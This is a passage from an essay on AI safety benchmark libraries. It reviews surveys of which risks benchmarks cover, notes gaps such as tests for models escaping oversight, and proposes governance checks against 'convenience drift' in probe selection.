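A familiar risk comes with a definition, sample prompts and often an earlier benchmark to copy. Customers already know why they should pay to test for it. A curator who proposes an unfamiliar risk has to supply all of this, and may be wrong about whether the risk exists.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by how much people already know about the risks they test. They classed 170 (81%) as tests of known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks. Five cover problems that specialists have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, such as models that perform worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

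The last figure is partly excusable, because nobody can write a fixed set of prompts for a risk they have not imagined. The five are harder to excuse, since researchers in neighbouring fields had already described those problems. Curators list the risks left out for only 72 benchmarks, though any curator could write such a list in an afternoon.

Even a long official list has this bias. Yu and colleagues examine AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its makers compared three older benchmarks with their list, and the most complete one covered 71% of the most detailed categories. AIR 2024 covers much more, but it includes only risks that regulators and company lawyers had already noticed.

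Prandi and colleagues compared six popular benchmarks with a different official list, from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code asks developers of the most powerful models to consider 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as making things up. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label which of these 22 items each of 194,955 questions from the benchmarks tests. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

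On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's questions tested a model's tendency to make things up. Across all six benchmarks, 31 questions tested cyberattack skills and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model can escape human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own.

The finding of "zero coverage" holds for these six benchmarks, but they are a poor sample of safety tests. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that large AI developers cite in public, and 59% of the questions come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They counted many of MMLU's factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up. According to their own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which are not among the six. A multiple-choice exam also could hardly test whether an agent copies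 itself to another computer.

Some of the labels are also hard to believe. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam consists of academic questions. Mistakes like these exaggerate coverage, so they do not weaken the finding that some areas have almost none, although the sample of only six does.

A vendor could set aside a tenth of each release's new probes for risks that have no category yet, using nominations from board members and outsiders. Most of these probes will probably find nothing. The board would have to accept that in advance, or the vendor will be tempted to use that share for something with more impressive results.

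### Uneven coverage and drift over time

None of these surveys shows that a library has drifted, because each describes a group of benchmarks at roughly one date. Suppose two libraries both have 14% of their probes in hard categories today, but two years ago one had 33% and the other had 5%. A survey taken today would find the same share in both, even though the first has drifted and the second has improved.

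Causes are just as hard to infer from a single count. Prandi and colleagues blame the imbalance they found on old concerns and "methodological convenience", but they measured neither. Li and colleagues read their own evidence more favourably. They think agent-safety benchmarks already cover a broad range of risks but that the methods lag behind. Solanke sees the best-known benchmarks clustering around risks that have long been easy to test, while newer or more specialised ones cover several risks that matter in real use. If so, the field could be getting broader while individual libraries get narrower.

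Showing drift would require dated releases of one library, sorted under the same category definitions, and a record of what the vendor removed. No safety library seems to have published such a series. AILuminate lists 12 hazards, down from 13 in its forerunner, but a single change doesn't establish a trend. For now, convenience drift is a plausible mechanism with good evidence for some of its parts.

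### What a board can require

A minimum number of probes per category is the easiest rule to enforce. If the minimum were 80, the hypothetical vendor would break the rule in the second quarter, when each hard category falls to about 72 probes. The easy categories would stay above 80 for more than two years. But the vendor could meet the minimum by filling the privacy category with requests that every system refuses, so a board should also set minimums for types of probe, such as long conversations, languages other than English and cases on which experts disagree.

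A public log of removals would reveal the problem even sooner. Each entry would give the probe's category, the date, the reason, who asked for the removal and how many systems had failed the probe. Hidden probes could appear under a code number. In the first quarter, the log would list 60 removals from the four hard categories and 16 from the eight easy ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Someone has to total the entries by category, because each reason may look sensible on its own. MLCommons has promised public policies on how it adds and retires prompts, but it has not mentioned a public list of retired prompts.

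The log records only what the vendor removes, so it has no entry for a probe that nobody wrote. Unless the log also includes every change of wording, a vendor could soften a probe without leaving a record.

Incident records can help the board identify missing probes. If 40 of last year's 200 reported incidents (20%) involved privacy, but only 3% of the library's probes do, the vendor should have to explain the difference. The board could also ask how often each situation arises in real use. A chatbot that fails 2% of privacy probes will do about ten times as much harm if one conversation in 1,000 raises a privacy problem than if one in 10,000 does, assuming equal traffic and severity. Yu and colleagues found in a similar calculation that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk.

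Comparing a test library with reported incidents works badly for rare disasters. Perhaps no chatbot has yet helped anyone release a deadly virus, in which case a library that followed incident counts would have no probes about it. Reports also miss harms that victims never trace back to an AI system, such as when an assistant gives a stalker the victim's address.

Probes commissioned from outsiders can make up for steady losses. If a hard category has 100 probes and the vendor removes 15% of them each quarter, 15 new probes a quarter from outsiders will keep it at 100. But the mix may still shift toward probes the vendor prefers if the vendor puts the new ones through the same filters, rejecting those that judges dispute or that fail to separate systems. The board could require the vendor to keep each commissioned probe for at least a year unless the outsiders agree that the probe is faulty.

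These checks depend on a board that still notices changes. In the example, the hard categories' share never falls by more than 3.1 percentage points in a quarter. A board that compares each release with the one before and objects to any fall of more than five points would approve all eight releases, although the share falls by almost 20 points in total. Members also get used to the vendor's explanations. After two years of hearing that disputed probes are unreliable, they may start nominating only risks that are easy to score.

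The board should therefore compare every release with the same earlier one, such as the first it approved. The vendor could run both versions on one current system. If the system fails 8% of the old probes and 4.5% of the new ones, the library has probably become easier. Old probes are more likely to have leaked, which would make the old version look too easy, so this comparison tends to understate drift.

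Every two years, people who have never worked with the board could review a mix of kept and removed probes without knowing which is which. If they would have kept most of the removed ones, the board and the vendor have drifted together. This check works less well if the reviewers share the board's training and assumptions, which is likely in a small field.

A fixed release can also tie the library to an outdated idea of what is dangerous. For example, the first version may have given far too little space to voice cloning. The board can vote to adopt a new baseline when the risks change, provided it publishes the reason and keeps comparing the library with the old baseline for a year or two.
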